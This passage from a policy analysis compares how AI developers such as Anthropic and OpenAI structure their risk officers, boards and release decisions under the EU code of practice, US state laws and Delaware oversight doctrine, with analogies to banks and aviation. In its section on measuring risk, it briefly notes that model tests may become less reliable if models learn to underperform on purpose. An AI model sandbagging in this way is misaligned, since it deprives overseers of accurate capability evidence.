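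A code of practice published on 10 July 2025 gives the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, for showing compliance with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on systemic risk. Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for managing that risk, and Measure 8.1 defines four responsibilities. The table shows who would hold each one at a large company, with the three lines added for comparison.

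| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | None (board level) |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | First |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a CRO, who does not run research or product development | Second |
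| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate | The head of internal audit, for example, or a relevant sub-committee | Third |

Only the holder of the assurance role has an explicit duty to inform the board. Measure 8.1 doesn't specify who receives the CRO's assessments, sets the CRO's pay or can dismiss the CRO. Like the Schuett and SaferAI proposals, it treats the auditor as the board's main source of information inside the company.

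The rule separating the CRO from research and product development also limits only what the CRO may run, so a CRO who reported to the head of research could apparently comply. So could one who was also the finance chief or general counsel, provided that person wasn't responsible for activities that might create systemic risk.

The CRO's rank is less clear. The person must belong to the "management body in its executive function", meaning the people who set the company's strategy and run it day to day. That seems to exclude a head of safety several levels below the chief executive. But Samwald and colleagues also give a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as an example of a suitable person, and at many American companies a vice president is not part of top management.

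Suppose a company's CRO assesses each new model and sends the results to the chief executive, who also decides the CRO's bonus. The chief executive's office summarizes the results in two pages for the board's risk committee. The head of research owns the risks, and an internal auditor reports to the board. This company appears to have assigned all four responsibilities as Measure 8.1 describes, but its CRO has at most a dotted reporting line to the committee.

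One could reasonably argue that this wouldn't be enough. Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, and a committee can't oversee risks that it hears about only from the chief executive. Under Measure 8.3, companies should also promote a healthy risk culture, one sign of which is that the people who assess risks have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to do so without bias. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, could rely on both passages, but it would still be arguing from general aims because the chapter has no rule about the CRO's reporting line.

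### "Presumed to be fulfilled"

The arrangement in the table is optional even for companies that have signed the code. Under Measure 8.1, they must define the four responsibilities and divide them among the levels of the organisation in a way that suits its structure. The measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if they adopt the arrangement in the table, as appropriate for the risks from their models.

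Lawyers call this kind of provision a safe harbour. A company that follows it can expect the AI Office to accept its division of responsibilities unless there is a good reason not to. A company that chooses another structure, such as a safety council and no CRO, may still comply but will have to explain its choice more fully. Smaller companies can follow an easier version, in which one director can take on oversight and the board's own periodic assessment can replace internal audit.

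The chapter states that following even the whole code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

### Resources and records

Measure 8.2 may help a CRO more than the job description in Measure 8.1 does. It requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to everyone responsible for systemic risk. A CRO who sees only the results that the research team selects, or who has no computing power to rerun a doubtful test, could argue that the company has broken this measure. The measure requires the resources to fit the risks but doesn't otherwise define how much is appropriate.

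The AI Office can also see how a company assigns these responsibilities, because each signatory must describe them in its safety framework and give the office an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final approval. The public may see only a summary.

Companies must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. These decisions would presumably include an override, where the chief executive releases a model against the CRO's objection. Under the code, the AI Office could therefore ask for a record of the override even though the CRO has no explicit duty to tell the company's own risk committee about it.

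### Who has signed, and what enforcement adds

In April 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. They must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance in another way and do not get the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories.

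The Act's duties on these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test models and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

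These penalties are for breaking the Act, which has no rule on reporting lines. The Commission would probably have to show that a CRO's poor reporting line had contributed to a failure to assess or mitigate a risk. It would then fine the company, whereas British regulators can also punish a bank's CRO personally.

CSET thinks the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But the chapter is much less demanding than bank regulators are about the CRO's position.

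### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company institutes internal governance controls, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen. This is a looser requirement than Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* suggests when it lists "internal governance systems" among the things developers must produce. The company chooses its own controls, which don't have to include a CRO or a board risk committee.

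But if a company promises a reporting line, the promise may become enforceable. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that announced quarterly meetings between its CRO and its risk committee would take a legal risk if it quietly stopped holding them. This gives companies some reason to keep their descriptions vague.

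SB 53 also creates one route to the board. A large developer must let employees who assess or manage critical safety risks report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. A warning can therefore reach the board even if the chief executive wants to suppress it, but this route is for exceptional cases. A risk committee mostly needs routine information from a CRO, such as how close a new model came to a danger level and how confident the testers are.

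New York came closer to naming a responsible person. The RAISE Act text on the New York State Senate's website required developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". This would not have guaranteed independence, since a company could have designated its head of research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law replaces the safety protocol that contained this requirement with a framework like California's. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks.

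New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its details could still change. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department regulates banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules already require their chief information security officers to report to the board in writing at least once a year. It therefore has experience writing this kind of rule, but the RAISE Act may not give it the power to apply one to AI companies.

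### The proposals in Congress

Three major proposals on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how they would control developers.

| Proposal | Main approach | Who would check the models or the company |
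|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions neither a risk officer nor a duty of the board. The sponsors' release on the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also mentions neither. It emphasises safety frameworks, incident reports, government oversight and civil penalties. The draft would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight", but this concerns people's control over AI development rather than directors' control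 over managers.

The FRONTIER Act's original version could have affected reporting lines indirectly. The July bill text (Office of Representative Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would have had licensed outside organisations assess the "governance policies and practices" of very large developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimated that about five companies would qualify. An assessor might well have asked whether such a company's CRO could reach the board. However, the test would have been whether governance and the other safeguards together reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026, the sponsor's summary), so a company could presumably have passed with a different structure.

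The commentary also criticised the July bill for not protecting whistleblowers. Employees, including a CRO, could have reported an incident to the regulator, but nothing in the bill would have stopped the company from firing them for it.

American lawmakers have so far focused mostly on checks from outside the company. The executive branch is also turning to outside checks. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Outside checkers don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, but they usually don't see the company's plans as early as a CRO does.

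### The Delaware duty to oversee

Directors of Delaware companies also have a duty of oversight, which judges developed in a series of lawsuits. The first involved Caremark, a health care company that had to pay about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments to doctors. In 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

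Under the test that Delaware's Supreme Court adopted ten years later, directors break this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its reports. Shareholders must show bad faith, so directors who try but do it badly are usually not held liable. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to people its products have hurt.

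*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) involved a board with no system for overseeing food safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders, managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to pass such warnings on. Its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food. The parties later settled for $60 million.

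A company that makes only AI models could have similar trouble explaining why its directors never discussed whether the models were dangerous. Having a CRO report to a board committee every quarter is an obvious way to avoid this. The reports and minutes would be evidence that the directors had tried to stay informed, and the CRO could pass on the kind of warning that never reached Blue Bell's board.

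Officers have a duty of oversight too, as the Court of Chancery confirmed in January 2023 in a case against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders had accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and to deal with serious warnings or report them upward. For a CRO, that area could cover most of the company's risks. If the chief executive ignores a warning, a CRO with a reporting line to the board can take it to the directors.

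A direct line from the CRO to the committee can also increase directors' legal risk. Suppose the CRO writes to the committee that a model's safeguards don't work, and the company then releases the model without the committee discussing the letter. Shareholders could use the letter to argue that the directors knowingly ignored a warning. Some directors might therefore prefer a vaguer report, though deliberately avoiding information could itself count as bad faith.

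The threat of a lawsuit is modest. The judge in *Caremark* called this type of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and courts still dismiss most such claims before trial. The McDonald's case ended within weeks of the ruling on officers. The court dismissed the claims against the directors, which left the board free to decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so the shareholders' claim against him also failed.

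Two other dismissals are closer to the problems of an AI company. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, including the oversight claims, holding that directors aren't liable under this duty just for failing to see how bad a business risk was. In 2022, it dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The court considered the reporting poor but saw no bad faith, and it gave weight to the directors not having allowed the company to break the law.

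Laws such as SB 53 could make future shareholder claims against directors of AI companies somewhat stronger. Delaware courts rarely punish directors for bad business decisions, and releasing a model with weak safeguards may look like one. But if the release also breaks a framework that the law requires the company to follow, shareholders can argue that the directors knowingly let the company break the law.

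Still, the duty mostly gives boards a reason to receive the CRO's reports, and little reason to control the CRO's pay or dismissal. Directors who only want protection from lawsuits could probably accept a dotted-line reporting relationship with the CRO.

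## Whom do the risk and safety heads of AI companies report to now?

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether the company has assessed its models' risks well enough to go ahead, and then inform the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release. Bank reformers wanted directors to have this kind of information and power, but neither arrangement depends on a risk chief who answers to both the chief executive and the board.

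### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in the first version of its safety framework, in September 2023, to appoint this officer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the next versions retained the promise. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current.

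Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists six duties for the officer:

- approving relevant decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy models, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving reports that the company may have broken the policy, and dealing with them
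- making judgement calls about what the policy means
- proposing changes to it

The first duty makes the officer a decision-maker, so Stelling and colleagues couldn't place an earlier version of the post in either the first line or the second. Reviewing contracts is closer to a bank CRO's work, and an officer who reads a contract before anyone signs it can object to an unrealistic launch date.

Some of the officer's duties conflict. The officer carries out the policy, interprets it and receives complaints that the company has broken it, so an employee who thinks the officer has misread the policy might have to complain to the officer. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by letting staff also send a report to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, one of the possible recipients must be a board member.

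The policy's governance section doesn't specify whom the officer reports to, who appoints or can dismiss the officer, or who sets the officer's pay. It describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", so the company could apparently give the job to someone well below the chief executive.

### The joint decision

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. The policy sets out how the company approves one:

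1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the officer read the report and the comments. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models that follow from it.
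4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.

Sending the internal comments to directors helps keep executives from filtering out objections. If an employee writes that the tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks were too easy, the directors can read the objection in the employee's own words, even if the chief executive and the officer decide that the tests were good enough. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so a misleading summary to the board would be hard to hide.

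The weakness of the normal procedure is that directors receive the objection after the decision. They could still tell the chief executive to stop, but they would be reversing a decision that two senior people had already made and others may have begun to act on.

The schedule also doesn't depend on model releases. Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next one is due between November 2026 and February 2027. If the company releases a much more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The policy's procedure for informing the board covers Risk Reports but doesn't expressly include these shorter analyses. However, the company must brief the trust regularly on training,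 tests and safeguards.

The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Read literally, a joint decision needs both of them, which would give the officer a veto. But that veto would be weak if the chief executive could replace the officer with someone who would give a different answer. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should ask how disagreements among management, the board and the trust would end, and whether the arrangements could survive the cost of a delay.

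### When the board and the trust must approve

Anthropic's board and the trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The marginal risk argument is that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks.

That argument has become more important. GovAI recalls that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't establish adequate protections before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This reasoning may be right, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to release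 a model, which is a good reason to require directors' approval.

The change probably weakened the officer as well. Under the old policy, an officer who opposed a release could point to a protection that the company had promised but not yet built. Under the new one, the officer more often has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, which a chief executive can more easily dispute. Anthropic still firmly commits to delay in one case, when it has or will soon have a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

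Much depends on who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major role". In one draft of a report, a company might concede that its model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, but argue that three rival models could too. In another draft of the same report, it might call its safeguards sufficient and mention the rivals in a single paragraph. The first draft clearly needs the approval of the board and the trust, while the second may need only that of the chief executive and the officer. The board and the trust receive the report either way, so they could object that the executives had put it in the wrong category, but again only after the decision.

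The board has more control over the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board also gets quarterly updates on reported breaches, confirmed or not, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

The trust has one power that doesn't rely on Anthropic's managers to interpret the evidence, which is to ask for an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. It must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. A review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. About once a year, outsiders also check whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. They would find out if a report never reached the board, but they don't assess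 whether the chief executive and the officer judged the risk correctly.

Outsiders may find these promises hard to enforce. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but Anthropic says it addresses that law's requirements in separate compliance documents. A breach of the officer's duties under the Responsible Scaling Policy might therefore not violate the framework that California can enforce.

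### A chief science officer as risk officer

The first people to hold the post were co-founders of the company. According to AI Productivity, a site that covers AI tools, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer. The governance section of version 3.4 doesn't name the current officer.

If Kaplan still holds both posts, he has the kind of double role that the Financial Stability Board warned banks against. As chief science officer, he would help shape the research that produces new models, and as Responsible Scaling Officer he would approve their release and decide whether the research behind the safety case was good enough. Even if he did this scrupulously, he might be poorly placed to notice faults in an approach he had chosen. The EU code, which Anthropic has signed, suggests giving the monitoring role to an executive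 who doesn't run research or products, so the company may need somebody else for that role.

This arrangement also has advantages. A chief science officer can tell a sound test from a badly designed one, hears of plans early and has the authority to get answers. A co-founder is also hard to sideline. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the seven co-founders own a company that has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A chief executive couldn't treat one of them as MF Global treated its CRO without risking a quarrel among the people who control the business.

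This protection belongs to Kaplan personally. An outsider hired to replace him would have the same six duties but no founder's vote, and would depend on whatever terms on dismissal and pay Anthropic had privately agreed to.

A founder's independence from the chief executive is also limited, because the two built the company together and presumably both own a large part of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chief executive and the officer would each accept one in five inadequate risk assessments. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4 per cent of the inadequate assessments. If the officer always comes to the chief executive's view, both will accept 20 per cent, and requiring the officer's approval catches no additional errors. Two founders who have worked closely for years are probably somewhere in between.

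### Anthropic's board and the trust

Anthropic has a board committee like the one a bank's CRO would report to. Sharma writes that the company's share filing describes a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security. The governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention this committee or private meetings between the officer and directors. It directs the officer's reports to the whole board and the trust.

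Anthropic began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The trust exists to protect that balance. It holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but generally let it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' company has most of the votes on the other three.

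This board is formally more independent of the chief executive than many company boards, but chief executive Dario Amodei sits on it and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement to have a majority of independent directors.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. With one seat empty, the board could split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. He would therefore have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop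 a release and the other three had not.

The trust also had a vacancy in October, with four members instead of five, when *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported its latest appointment. Stubbs joined Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis. They have experience of large institutions and difficult evidence, but none made a career in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees will therefore depend more on the officer's explanations, or on the external reviews they can request.

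The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn reports nothing to suggest that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Still, if trustees can become executives, some may hesitate to annoy the managers who would hire them. That would weaken the trust's independence from management, which is what makes it useful to a risk officer.

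Opinions differ on how much power the trust has. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, called choosing five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He also said he had seen nothing in the company's prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy does contain such a requirement for marginal risk, but the policy is voluntary and the board can amend it.

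Mowshowitz reads the share filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left. Outside shareholders could do little to help the trustees. Sharma notes that to enforce the trust agreement, an investor must hold at least 10 per cent of the votes in certain classes of share for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford that at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

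The trust's strongest power, replacing some of the directors, is slow to use. Trustees who learned of a dangerous release three days beforehand could ask the directors to intervene, or in principle use that power, but the policy gives them no general right to order a halt.

### OpenAI's chief executive and safety staff

At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though a body of directors can order a halt. The advisory group does much of a CRO's analytical work, but it is part of management and, unlike Anthropic's officer, has no joint vote.

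In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety work under a vice president of research and safety. In August, there was a dispute over whether the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks from its models. Keeping safety inside research has strengths and weaknesses. One weakness is that if the people who run safety tests work for the vice president, a doubtful result has to go through someone with research goals to meet before it reaches the chief executive.

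### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release.

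OpenAI's committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a rule or relied on a particular argument, and could act because the tests seemed unconvincing. This power is broader than that of Anthropic's trust, because at Anthropic the formal need for approval depends on the kind of argument the company makes for going ahead. It resembles the power to block large transactions that Walker wanted for bank risk committees. Because the committee's power rests on an agreement with a state official, OpenAI presumably can't remove it as easily as it could rewrite its own policy.

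The committee can use this power well only if it hears about doubtful tests from other people as well as Altman and the head of research and safety. Two appointments may help. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the foundation's board but not the commercial company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Christiano can hear the company discuss its commercial plans and has the technical knowledge to ask about the tests behind them. That gives the foundation some of the early access that a CRO would have, although an observer sees much less than an executive who works there every day.

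Most of the overlap between the two boards remains. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals, but pointed out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well such a company governs itself because it doesn't have to publish much.

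OpenAI's history is a reason to be cautious about relying on formal powers. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. After employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted him out then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

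It does show that directors can have an undisputed legal right to make a decision and still be unable to make it last. The committee's newer power to delay a model may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because a month's delay would cost money and cause arguments but wouldn't force employees and investors to choose between the board and the chief executive. Even so, a risk officer who took a warning to the committee would want to know whether its members could withstand the kind of pressure their predecessors faced.

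### The two companies side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest role to a CRO | Responsible Scaling Officer | Vice president of research and safety; an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models |
| Direct superior | Not specified in the Responsible Scaling Policy | The advisory group makes its recommendations to the chief executive |
| Other duties held | Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also chief science officer | The vice president is also responsible for research |
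| Board body | Safety and risk committee; the full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive Risk Reports | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation |
| Who normally decides on a release | Chief executive and officer together | Chief executive or a designated alternative |
| Who else can stop a release | The board; the trust can refuse approval if the case depends on marginal risk | Safety and Security Committee, even if the model meets the company's thresholds |

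Anthropic has a better arrangement for telling directors what employees think, while OpenAI's directors have clearer power to act on what they learn. At both companies, the person whose role is closest to a CRO's has also had research duties.

Independent ratings don't capture these differences well. A company could meet the 2025 criteria on risk officers from both Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute even if its risk officer also led research and could be dismissed at will by the chief executive. A committee that can halt releases, as OpenAI's can, would earn no credit under a criterion based only on whether a company has a risk officer.

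## Where does the comparison with banks fail?

A bank's CRO can check many risk estimates against results, and can usually rely on a supervisor with the power to punish the bank for ignoring those estimates. An AI company's CRO has much less opportunity to check estimates and much less support from regulators, so a reporting line to the board is more important. But that line may also achieve less, because at some AI companies a founder holds enough votes to defeat any committee that sides with the CRO.

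### Checking the estimates

Value at risk, a common estimate of a bank's trading risk, is a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank with an accurate estimate should exceed it about 2.5 times a year. Supervisors count these breaches and sort the results into green, amber and red zones. The table gives the chance of each result, using figures from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

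| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | If losses exceed the estimate on 1% of days, as they should | If they exceed it on 3% of days | If they exceed it on 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 10.8% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

A bank whose losses exceed the estimate five times as often as they should has only a 0.5 per cent chance of staying in the green zone for a year.

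Suppose an AI company's CRO puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, while the head of research puts it at 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90 per cent likely if the CRO is right and 99 per cent likely if the head of research is right. A director who started out thinking the two figures equally credible should then favour the head of research's by only 52 to 48. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to reject the CRO's figure by the usual statistical standard.

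A bank's CRO can tell the head of trading, for example, that losses have exceeded the estimate seven times since January. The head of trading can dispute the reasons but not the number. When the CRO and the head of research at an AI company disagree about a release, both have only their judgement. The head of research has an unfair advantage, because every release that goes well makes the CRO look too cautious, even though it provides almost no evidence that the CRO was wrong.

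A CRO who can't win arguments by pointing to results depends more on formal protection, so the measurement problem strengthens the case for giving the board control over the CRO's pay and dismissal. But it also makes that control harder to use well, because directors can't tell from results whether their CRO is careful or alarmist.

AI companies get frequent results from testing their models, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that these mostly measure what a model can do. A test might show that a model can complete most steps of a cyberattack, but not how many criminals would use it or how much damage they would cause. The tests may also become less reliable if models learn to underperform on purpose. Still, if the company has set a danger level in advance, the CRO can point to a test result above it as something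 like a breach of a bank's risk limit.

### Rare risks at banks

Banks' worst risks, like those of AI companies, are rare and badly measured. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledges several limits to its check on banks' risk models, which counts the days when losses exceed the value-at-risk estimate. The check works for one-day losses, but over longer periods a bank's positions change too much for the comparison to mean much. No single number of breaches reliably separates good models from bad ones, and extreme losses may be more common than standard formulas assume. Value at risk also doesn't indicate how large a loss will be once it passes the estimate. Archegos's default on Credit Suisse was a single event, and a count of daily breaches would have been little help in predicting it.

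This reply is largely right. Regulators adopted dual reporting after a rare crisis that many banks' figures had failed to predict, so poor measurement alone isn't a reason to reject it for AI. But an AI company's CRO has fewer chances than a bank's to earn directors' trust on everyday risks and then rely on it when warning about a rare one.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI differs from finance in a deeper way, because people can't list all the possible disasters, let alone estimate how likely each one is. In finance, they know at least some of what can go wrong from history or theory.

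However, Carpenter and colleagues also describe how insurers handle a similar problem. A US government programme requires them to estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and insurers must estimate the costs of property damage, interrupted business and medical care for workers. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write equally detailed AI scenarios and a separate group to estimate their likelihood and cost. Nobody could check those estimates against experience either, but directors could see the assumptions behind them and ask the head of research which ones are wrong.

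### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power and aviation also have to prevent disasters too rare to count. The US aviation regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

Touzet and colleagues explain that these industries combine two methods. One breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each, partly from records of how often components fail. A 1975 American study first applied this method systematically to reactors. It gained influence after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with older methods.

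The other method is a pass-or-fail test. A reactor's emergency cooling must prevent damage to the core after a sudden loss of coolant, even if the worst single failure of a safety system also occurs. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however unlikely that failure is.

A pass-or-fail test gives a safety officer a lot of authority. In aviation, for example, the officer only has to show that a plane couldn't climb if an engine failed, not persuade anyone that the engine will fail. A danger level in an AI company's safety framework can work similarly, but Touzet and colleagues think current AI models can't support equally strong guarantees. Developers train a model on data and can explain only a little of how it works, whereas engineers build a reactor from parts they understand.

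Breaking an AI disaster into steps is also difficult. If two independent safety systems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Two safeguards on an AI model are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker will look for a request that gets past both.

Researchers differ on how much AI companies can learn from these industries. Stelling and colleagues judge AI companies against principles adapted from these industries and attribute the low scores to the field being young. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, agree that some problems arise because companies don't apply accepted methods, but think others arise because those methods don't fit frontier AI well. Either way, the two industries are a better model than banks for what a CRO should enforce, which is standards fixed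 in advance. They are much less useful for deciding whom the CRO should report to.

### Whom the CRO can appeal to

A bank that underestimates its trading risk may have to hold more capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* raises the multiplier on the bank's risk figure from 1.5 to 2 after ten breaches in a year. In simplified terms, a bank with a risk figure of $1 billion would need $2 billion of capital instead of $1.5 billion. The supervisor can also stop the bank from using its own model to calculate the requirement. Under US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), banks repeat the count every quarter. A bank's CRO who is losing an argument can therefore warn the chief executive that the supervisor will probably raise the same point, and that money is at stake.

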